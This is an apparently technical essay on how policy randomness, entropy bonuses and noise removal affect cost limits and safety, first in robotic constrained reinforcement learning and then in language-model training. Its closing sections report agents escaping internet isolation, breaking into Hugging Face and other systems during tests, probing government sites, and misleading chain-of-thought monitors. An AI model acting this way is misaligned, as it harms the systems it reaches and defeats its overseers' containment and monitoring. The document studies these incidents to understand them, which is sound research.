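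The gap can be much wider in longer tasks. Suppose a robot passes ten forks, goes left at each with probability 51%, and hits something only if it goes left all ten times. It collides in about 0.12% of episodes when it samples its actions, but in every episode when it always takes the most probable one. The example is contrived, but it shows that a very low collision rate in training does not guarantee that the policy will be safe once the randomness is switched off.

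Plotting each policy's expected cost against its expected reward shows why the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random, as Altman proved in 1999. In the one-step problem, the two deterministic policies are the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the random policies fill the line between them. With a cost limit of 0.6, the best policy is at (0.6, 0.6), which only a random policy can reach. The best deterministic policy within the limit always takes the safe action, but taking the mode of the best random policy gives the other deterministic policy, which exceeds the limit.

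In a larger finite CMDP, the possible pairs of cost and reward fill a polygon with deterministic policies at its corners. With a single cost limit, there is always a best policy that randomises in at most one state. A SAC policy is random in every state, so most of its randomness comes from the entropy term and the Gaussian actor and isn't needed to meet the limit.

Randomness can also help without a cost limit, if the agent can't observe everything that matters. Suppose a cleaning robot can't tell two corners apart, and must turn left to leave one and right to leave the other. Any deterministic rule leaves it stuck forever in one of them, but flipping a coin at each attempt gets it out after two attempts on average. *Generative Modelling of Stochastic Actions with Arbitrary Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a toy task in which the best random policy can be arbitrarily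 better than any deterministic one, and argues that many resource allocation problems also call for random policies.

An engineer can keep the randomness, for example by choosing at random between two deterministic policies at the start of each day. The average cost then stays within the limit. If this gamble is unacceptable, a limit on average cost was probably the wrong constraint.

### When the average action is not an average outcome

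Continuous actions allow compromises that a choice between two routes does not, and noise often raises their expected cost. Suppose a robot chooses a velocity v, earns a reward of v and has a cost of v². If its Gaussian policy has a standard deviation of 0.3, its expected cost is the square of the mean plus 0.09. If the expected cost must not exceed 0.25, the best mean is 0.4. Switching off the noise leaves the expected reward at 0.4 and lowers the cost to 0.16. The deployed robot is safe but slower than necessary, because without noise it could drive at 0.5 and still meet the limit.

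Switching off the randomness makes a policy less safe if its mean action is an unsafe one between two good options. Suppose a car draws its steering commands from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and hits a tree if the command falls between −0.1 and 0.1. It hits the tree on 16% of attempts when it samples, but on every attempt when it always uses the mean.

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, studied a constraint on how an episode ends. They simulated a heavy-duty hybrid vehicle whose battery must finish each trip between 54.8% and 55.2% charged. If the violation is the distance between the final charge and this band, they prove that

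violation without noise ≤ average violation with noise + ½ C Σₜ σₜ².

Here σₜ² is the total variance of the noise at step t, and C is an upper bound on how sharply the final state curves as a function of the actions. If the final state is a linear function of the actions, C is zero, and the deterministic policy's violation is no larger than the random policy's average. Otherwise, the noise can shift the average outcome, and the policy learns to compensate for that shift, which disappears when the noise is switched off.

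For example, suppose a motor wastes energy equal to the square of its command, and its commands average zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 wastes 0.01 units per step, or 10 units over 1,000 steps. This total varies by about 0.45 units between episodes, so a policy can learn to bring 10 extra units and finish close to its target every time. If the noise is then switched off, it finishes 10 units above the target.

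The theorem shows only that meeting the constraint while sampling doesn't guarantee that the deterministic policy will meet it. It also holds the engine's on/off decisions fixed, but these are discrete choices, and taking their mode can cause the same sudden jumps as in the one-step problem.

Rownak and colleagues compared their method with PPO-Lagrangian, using ten training runs for each. Every run produced one policy that could follow different priorities among goals such as low fuel use and low emissions, and they tested each policy deterministically with 32 sets of priorities. Late in training, more than 99% of sampled trips ended in the band for both methods.

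When the policies were run deterministically on a highway route used in training, the proposed method ended in the band for an average of 31.9 of the 32 sets of priorities, and PPO-Lagrangian for 25.0. In two of the PPO-Lagrangian runs, 26 and 30 of the 32 trips ended between 0.7 and 8.2 percentage points below the band, even though more than 99.7% of sampled trips on that route had succeeded. The test included extreme priorities that training rarely sampled, which could explain some of these failures but not 30 out of 32.

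On a route that neither method had trained on, the averages were 26.7 and 5.1. That gap is larger but harder to interpret, because the agents faced both an unfamiliar route and the loss of noise.

The learned penalty λ can also fall too early, because it keeps falling while the sampled trips succeed, even if the deterministic policy is still outside the band. Rownak and colleagues therefore never let λ fall below a fixed floor. Without the floor, λ dropped to between 2% and 11% of its initial values, and the deterministic policy stayed in the band on all routes for only 20 consecutive updates. However, this stretch ranged from 0 to 200 updates with different floors, and each variant was trained only once, so the evidence for the floor is weak.

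A more direct remedy would be to run the deterministic policy occasionally during training and adjust λ according to its cost. On a real robot, those test episodes could cause harm too.

### How much noise still gives a good deterministic policy?

Montenegro and colleagues' 2024 paper gives general bounds on what changes when the noise stops. They start from a deterministic policy μ(s) with parameters θ and add noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, either to every action or to the parameters once per episode. If J_D is the expected return without noise and J_A the expected return with action noise, then

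|J_D(θ) − J_A(θ)| ≤ Lσ√d,

where d is the number of action dimensions and L measures how strongly the return responds to a change in the actions. The parameters that are best with noise are also within 2Lσ√d of the best deterministic policy. The factor of 2 arises because noise can make the learned policy look better by up to Lσ√d and the best deterministic policy look worse by the same amount.

Montenegro and colleagues also construct a problem in which the loss is at least 0.28Lσ√d, so a better proof could not remove the dependence on σ. But L can grow like 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99. The bound is therefore more useful for showing how the loss depends on σ than for predicting how large the loss will be.

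A smaller σ brings the training objective closer to that of the deterministic policy used after training, but makes learning harder. The gradient for a Gaussian policy contains the factor (a − μ)/σ², whose variance is 1/σ². Reducing σ from 0.3 to 0.03 makes this variance 100 times larger, so the algorithm needs about 100 times as much data to estimate the gradient equally precisely.

In Montenegro and colleagues' bound, the number of samples grows like 1/ε³ with a fixed σ, where ε is the permitted error, but a further error proportional to σ remains. Removing that error requires shrinking σ in proportion to ε, which raises the growth to 1/ε⁵ for smooth problems. Cutting the permitted error to a tenth then multiplies the samples by 100,000, compared with 1,000 for a fixed σ. They present this as proof that convergence is possible, not as advice on how to set σ.

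The proof also assumes that wherever the gradient is close to zero, the policy is nearly as good as the best one. This assumption rules out bad local optima, which are a common problem in practice.

With parameter noise, the number of parameters replaces the number of action dimensions in the bounds. Action noise disturbs every step separately, which multiplies the samples needed by 1/(1 − γ) and puts it at a disadvantage in long tasks. For a robot arm with 7 joints and γ = 0.99, the relevant factor for action noise is about 7 × 100 = 700. At equal σ, the bound therefore favours parameter noise for a linear controller with 98 parameters, but action noise for a network with 10,000.

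Montenegro and colleagues tested five noise variances, from 0.01 to 100, on three simulated robots with linear controllers. They ran 2,000 updates of 100 episodes each and repeated each experiment five times. The gap between the noisy and noise-free returns grew with the variance, as the theory predicts. The table shows which variance produced the best deterministic policy with each kind of noise.

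| Task | Best variance, action noise | Best variance, parameter noise | Kind of noise with the higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 10 | Parameter noise |
| Hopper | 10 | 1 | Action noise |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 1 | Action noise |

An intermediate variance worked best, so the trade-off is real. The comparison between the two kinds of noise also fits the theory, since Swimmer had the fewest parameters and the longest episodes. But with only three tasks, other differences between the robots could explain that result.

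These experiments measured returns but not safety, so they can't show which variance is safest. Actions on Hopper and HalfCheetah should lie between −1 and 1, but with a mean of zero and a variance of 10, about 75% of samples fall outside that range. The noise that gives the best deterministic policy in a simulator might break a real robot. The algorithms were also plain policy-gradient methods without a learned critic, so the results may not carry over to SAC or PPO.

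### Adding cost limits to the theory

*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to problems with one or more cost limits. Each expected cost also changes by at most Lσ√d when the noise is switched off, where L now measures how strongly that cost responds to the actions. If L is 20, σ is 0.05 and there is one action dimension, the cost can rise by at most 1. Training with a limit of 24 would then keep the deterministic policy's expected cost within 25.

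The theorem requires the expected cost to change gradually with the actions. Suppose a gripper cracks a glass when its force exceeds 0.2, and the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at that point. In a deterministic environment, this cost doesn't meet the requirement, because an arbitrarily small change in the command can crack the glass. A cost equal to the excess force would meet it. Many safety benchmarks count unsafe steps, so the theorem may not apply to them.

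Their algorithm, C-PG, learns a multiplier for each limit. The gap in the penalised objective is at most

(1 + Σλ)Lσ√d,

where Σλ is the sum of the multipliers. Noise therefore matters more when a strict limit needs a large penalty. Under the right conditions, C-PG's final policy has nearly the best return after the noise is off, and its expected violation is small. One can also aim for no violation at all by training with slightly stricter limits.

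One of the theorem's conditions is that the deterministic problem has a saddle point. Roughly, this means that for some multipliers, the best deterministic policy also maximises reward minus the weighted costs, and it exactly meets any limit whose multiplier is positive. The one-step problem with a limit of 0.6 has no such point. If λ is below 1, the agent prefers the risky action and breaks the limit. If λ is 1 or more, the safe action is at least as good, but its cost is below the limit, so λ should fall again. The theorem is consistent with Altman's result because it excludes problems like this one, where the best policy has to be random.

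Choosing σ is also harder with limits than without them. C-PG stabilises the multipliers by adding a small penalty on their squares, with weight ω. Montenegro and colleagues suggest shrinking both σ and ω in proportion to ε, which requires on the order of 1/ε⁸ samples in the hardest case, ignoring logarithmic factors. But in the worst case the multipliers could be as large as a constant divided by ω. Part of the bound is then proportional to σ/ω, which doesn't shrink because σ and ω shrink at the same rate. Making σ proportional to ε² would fix this, but raise the number of samples to the order of 1/ε¹⁰. If the multipliers stay well below their worst-case size, the original choice may be good enough.

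They report that C-PG was effective on constrained control tasks, particularly when they deployed deterministic policies. They also warn that the very low noise they recommend on theoretical grounds may slow learning in practice.

### Turning the noise down during training

A natural compromise is to start with plenty of noise and reduce it gradually. The agent can explore widely at first, and by the end of training its sampled policy is almost the same as the deployed one, so the measured cost is a better guide to the cost after deployment. The actor and λ also have time to adapt, which they wouldn't if the noise were removed all at once.

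Theory gives little guidance on how fast to reduce σ, the standard deviation of the policy's noise. Montenegro and colleagues keep σ fixed in their 2024 analysis and leave schedules to future work. They point out that learning σ during training, as many practical algorithms do, invalidates the known guarantees on how many samples basic policy gradient methods need. In SAC, lowering the entropy target by 1 nat per action dimension divides σ by about 2.7. If the target stays fixed, SAC keeps its noise until the end of training.

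Lowering the noise during training can also remove a useful safety margin. When σ is 0.089, the gripper needs a margin of about 0.38 from its force limit. When σ is 0.02, a margin of 0.09 protects it equally well from its own noise. If a firmer grip earns more reward, the gripper will move closer to the limit as the noise falls. The deployed policy then has a margin of 0.09 against worn parts or a faulty sensor, whereas switching off the original noise in one step after training would have left 0.38. Massiani and colleagues advise against lowering the temperature for the same reason.

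A schedule doesn't help if the cost limit requires a random policy. In the one-step problem with a limit of 0.6, raising λ by 0.1 above its equilibrium value lowers the probability of the risky action from 60% to 58% at a temperature of 1, but to less than 0.01% at a temperature of 0.01. At the lower temperature, the agent may keep switching between its two options, as the delivery robot does without entropy, so its final policy depends on when training stops.

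The extreme case is to train without any policy noise. Montenegro and colleagues discuss D-PGPD, an algorithm by Rozada and others (2025) that learns a deterministic policy under a cost limit and relies on the environment's own randomness for exploration. The agent behaves the same way in training and in use, but it may never try the actions it needs to learn about. When D-PGPD learns from samples, its bound on the number of trial runs grows like 1/ε¹⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by about 260,000.

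## Do these results carry over to language models trained by reinforcement learning?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers now often train these models with reinforcement learning to solve mathematical problems, write code and operate software tools. Much of the theory about entropy still applies, because the model's policy is a softmax and it explores by random sampling. But many of the training algorithms have no critic, and a harmful act usually takes many tokens.

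### Tokens, responses and missing critics

The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The network scores every token in its vocabulary (152,064 in one version of Qwen2.5, a family of open models). The program then samples one token from the softmax of these scores, adds it to the text and repeats. For a maths problem, the reward usually comes only at the end, when another program checks the answer.

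One can treat each token as an action, or the whole response as a single action. *SeeUPO* (2026) calls these token-level and sequence-level reinforcement learning. At the sequence level, answering a maths problem is a single decision with an enormous number of possible actions.

PPO trains a critic to estimate V(s), as it does for robots. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative, has no critic. As *DAPO* (2025) explains, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one the advantage

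Â = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 out of 16 responses are correct, the correct responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether it is part of a key reasoning step or just a comma. If all 16 responses are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

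GRPO is therefore not an actor-critic algorithm. Results about softmax policies, policy gradients and the entropy bonus still apply to it, but results that depend on a critic do not, including SAC's way of valuing future entropy. Some newer methods, such as VAPO and ORZ, use a critic again (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*).

The deployed policy can differ from the training policy here too. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, sampled at a temperature of 1 when they trained with their own remedies for entropy loss. They tested at 0.6 on some benchmarks, and on the rest they always took the most probable token. (This sampling temperature divides the scores before the softmax. It is separate from α, the weight of entropy in the training objective.)

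### Entropy falls early

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with up to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems. When nothing was done to preserve entropy, it dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps used up 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the improvement in test performance.

They found that accuracy R and average token entropy H followed a simple curve:

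R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, accuracy is 27% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 34% at 0.25 and 40% at zero. The last figure, b − a, is a ceiling, because the model has no entropy left to lose. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

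*Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) takes this relation to mean that lower entropy generally goes with better performance. Cui and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, that developers should preserve entropy so the model can keep improving. The curve can't show which interpretation is right, because entropy and accuracy both change steadily during training and would trace a smooth curve even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues concede that other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and data.

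Their explanation of the fall is more convincing. For a softmax with a separate score for each action, a small natural policy gradient step changes the entropy in a state by approximately

ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π(a|s), A(s,a) ),

where η is the learning rate and Cov is the covariance over actions drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the actions that the model already favours are also the better ones. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and only one of them leads to a reward of 1. If the common token is right, the covariance is 0.198 and entropy falls. If the rare token is right, the covariance is −0.198 and entropy rises.

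At least on easy problems, a pretrained model usually gives good tokens higher probability, so training mostly makes it more certain. In Cui and colleagues' measurements, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was higher for easier prompts. A few tokens had an outsized effect. In the first step of one run, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

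Other work confirms that the fall in entropy is common. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) observed it under GRPO in Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that lost more entropy were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

### Does a plain entropy bonus help?

Cui and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, an entropy bonus, at four weights. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and at 0.01 the entropy exploded. A weight of 0.005 kept the entropy stable, but the model did no better than the baselines.

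*What Broke & Why*, a practitioners' account from November 2026, concludes after two failed attempts that a global bonus "has no stable setting", because the pressure towards certainty changes during training while the bonus stays fixed. This goes too far as a general claim, since Cui and colleagues did find a stable setting, but their result also shows that stable entropy doesn't guarantee better answers.

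An entropy bonus is harder to tune for a language model than for a robot, and Hu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the vocabulary. They report that in Qwen2.5-7B, fewer than five tokens typically have a probability above one in a million. The derivative of entropy with respect to a token's probability π is −(1 + log π), which is large for all the other tokens. If 150,000 tokens each have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, these derivatives sum to about 3.3 million.

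This sum exaggerates the problem, because training changes the scores, and the bonus's push on a token's score is also proportional to the token's probability. In the same example, the total push on the 150,000 rare scores is only about 0.0003 while the policy is nearly certain. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out this part of the update. Their point about length is stronger, because even if each token has only a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, a response of 8,000 tokens will almost certainly contain some, and the model has to continue from it.

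Even a well-tuned bonus doesn't tell the model where to explore. *SAGE* (2026) derives the best policy when the objective includes an entropy bonus with weight α and a penalty with weight β for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before training:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/(α+β)) exp( r(x,y)/(α+β) ),

where y is a whole response to the prompt x. The bonus flattens everything at once, both the differences in reward and the preferences of the reference model. This could matter for safety if the reward ignores harm. Suppose two responses earn the same reward, and the reference model makes the harmful one a million times less likely than the other. Without a bonus the ratio stays at a million, but with α = β it shrinks to a thousand. (This is the theoretical optimum, which a real training run may never reach.)

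Since a fixed weight works badly, several groups adjust it during training, as SAC does with its temperature. *PAEC* (2026) sets its target relative to the model's initial entropy and accounts for the difficulty of each problem. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another entropy controller and notes that computing the bonus exactly also takes a lot of memory, because the program must store a score for every token in the vocabulary at every step. For one 16,384-token response from Qwen2.5-7B, that is about 10 gigabytes at standard precision.

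The results in 2026 are still mixed. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds strong performance both with and without entropy bonuses. *Policy Split* (2026) reports that rewarding either high or low entropy in the normal mode of a small Qwen3 model lowered performance. A plain entropy bonus can apparently hurt language models, and there is little evidence that it reliably helps them.

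### Clipping and other remedies

*DAPO* instead changes a rule that PPO and GRPO share. The rule compares a token's new probability with its old one, and normally stops rewarding an increase once the ratio exceeds 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise to only about 0.012 in one round of updates, while one at 0.9 has no effective limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. So the rule holds back rare tokens even when they lead to correct answers.

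The remedy, clip-higher, raises the upper limit to 1.28. A token whose probability grew by the maximum every round would then go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 rounds instead of 22. The lower limit stays at 0.8 because lowering it would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero.

On Qwen2.5-32B, clip-higher kept entropy higher and raised the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 36% to 38%. All of *DAPO*'s changes together raised the score from 30% to 50%, so clip-higher accounts for a small part of the gain, at least in the order the team added them. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), by a separate team, also found that clip-higher helps retain entropy.

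Cui and colleagues target the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov randomly selects some of them, about 0.02% of all tokens, and drops them from the update. KL-Cov keeps them but penalises any change in their probabilities. The table shows average benchmark scores (in per cent) from their experiments and from a later comparison by Hu and colleagues. The benchmarks differ, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

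| Method | Cui, Qwen2.5-7B | Cui, Qwen2.5-32B | Hu, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 41.2 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | not tested alone |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 39.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 39.3 |

Cui and colleagues' methods clearly beat GRPO in their own experiments, especially with the larger model, but did worse than GRPO when Hu and colleagues tried them. Hu and colleagues capped responses at half the length, which may explain some of the difference. It is too early to call any of these methods a reliable improvement.

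Hu and colleagues' own method, Info-GRPO, adds a random number from 1 to 10 to the prompt for half of the responses. It rewards entropy on the original prompt and penalises it when the prompt contains the number. The model can then learn to try a different approach for each number and follow it consistently. This resembles parameter noise in robots, where one random draw changes the behaviour for a whole episode. Info-GRPO had the highest average score on all four models tested, but on Qwen2.5-7B it beat GRPO by only 0.2 points.

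These experiments measured correct answers to maths and coding problems. They don't show whether higher or lower entropy makes a language model safer.

### Why token entropy says little about harmful acts

A robot gripper can break a glass with one randomly sampled action, but an agent that uses software tools has to write a long, precise command to do comparable damage. If a command needs 50 tokens and the model gives each a 1% chance, the probability of writing it by accident is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. So random sampling matters mainly when the model chooses between plans that it can already carry out.

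Suppose an agent has been unable to finish a task with the tools it is allowed to use. At one token, it chooses with probability 0.3 to look for a way round the restriction, and it then writes the remaining 199 tokens of whichever plan it has chosen with near certainty. The entropy at the choice is 0.61 nats, but the average over all 200 tokens is only 0.003. The agent looks almost deterministic if we measure only the average, yet it tries to get round the restriction in 30% of runs.

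High entropy can be just as misleading. An agent might choose between two synonyms at each of 200 tokens, with an average entropy of 0.69 nats, and carry out the same forbidden act every time. The probability of an act is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that perform it:

P(act) = Σ_y π(y|x), over all responses y that perform the act.

Each text can be extremely improbable while the act is certain.

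Evidence from real agents fits the idea that uncertainty is concentrated in a few places. *ResT* (2025) describes tool names, arguments and format markers as low-entropy tokens, and the survey of modular reinforcement learning reports that planning tokens have higher entropy than tokens that carry out a plan. Average entropy therefore depends heavily on how much routine text surrounds a decision. *AlphaDiana* (2026) found that a model's incorrect runs had either lower or higher average token entropy than its correct runs, depending on the software through which it used its tools.

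Lowering the sampling temperature doesn't reliably prevent violations, because always taking the most probable token can make a violation certain, just as switching off a robot's randomness can. Finding the probability of an act requires running the agent many times from the same situation and counting how often the act occurs.

### Agents that exceeded their permitted scope

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got round controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had earlier said that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem".

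This account describes purposeful behaviour rather than an unlucky random action. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report on the company's findings, the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes changes to pretraining and reinforcement learning as well as stronger containment. This suggests that OpenAI sees training as part of the problem, but it doesn't show which rewards, if any, produced the behaviour. The independent analysis by the research firms METR and Redwood Research can't show this either, because OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

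Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic identified two recurring faults: the models misread or ignored evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to risk harm to complete their task.

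Its researchers also measured how much the model's behaviour depended on chance. They returned the model, Claude Mythos 5, to two points in its run, changed some of the evidence and let it continue several times. It went on to act outside its test environment in roughly 74% to 89% of continuations from the first point and about 45% from the second, so an unlikely random choice can't explain the behaviour. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference, although an unambiguous statement that they were stopped it from continuing its attack by the original route.

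In another incident, an internal research model stopped after detecting that it was on the real internet. It carried on in most of the repeated continuations, so chance may have limited the damage.

Each continuation in these experiments started partway through a run, when the model had already taken questionable steps, so the figures don't measure how likely a model is to misbehave when it starts from the beginning. Anthropic therefore also built a simulated version of the situation, in which Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

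These rates are compatible with very few recorded incidents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as the four, which involved seven runs. Seven runs is about one in 69 million, but most of the transcripts presumably offered no opportunity for such an incident, so the probability could still be high in the unusual situations that do.

Training could plausibly have reinforced the rule-breaking. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a task that it can't solve as intended, and one attempt earns the reward by breaking a rule. GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others −0.26. *DAPO*'s filter discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so it would exclude the task from training until the agent found the loophole. Random sampling would produce the first example, and training on the reward would make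 such attempts more common.

Anthropic looked for signs that training had reinforced biased reasoning, but didn't find a definite cause. Its researchers saw biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more frequent during training, so they infer that their training tasks do not directly reward it. Adding training tasks aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The evidence supports the view that the behaviour is purposeful, but doesn't establish that reinforcement learning created it.

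Anthropic suspended some of its testing. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company resumed with changes to containment, monitoring and the rules for outside testers. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI's September pause as its second in three months, after one that followed the Hugging Face breach. Condon reported that OpenAI announced the September pause hours after disclosing that agents searching government websites had gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI's later explanation was that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

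OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had barred internet access during training and had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found several, which OpenAI then closed.

Blocking internet access, like masking a robot's unsafe actions, works regardless of the agent's goal, but it fails if the agent finds a gap the designer overlooked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several such weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards,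 but they had not verified this.

An agent's written reasoning can also mislead the monitors that judge it. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its incidents and found that they would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's separate live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviours in tests.
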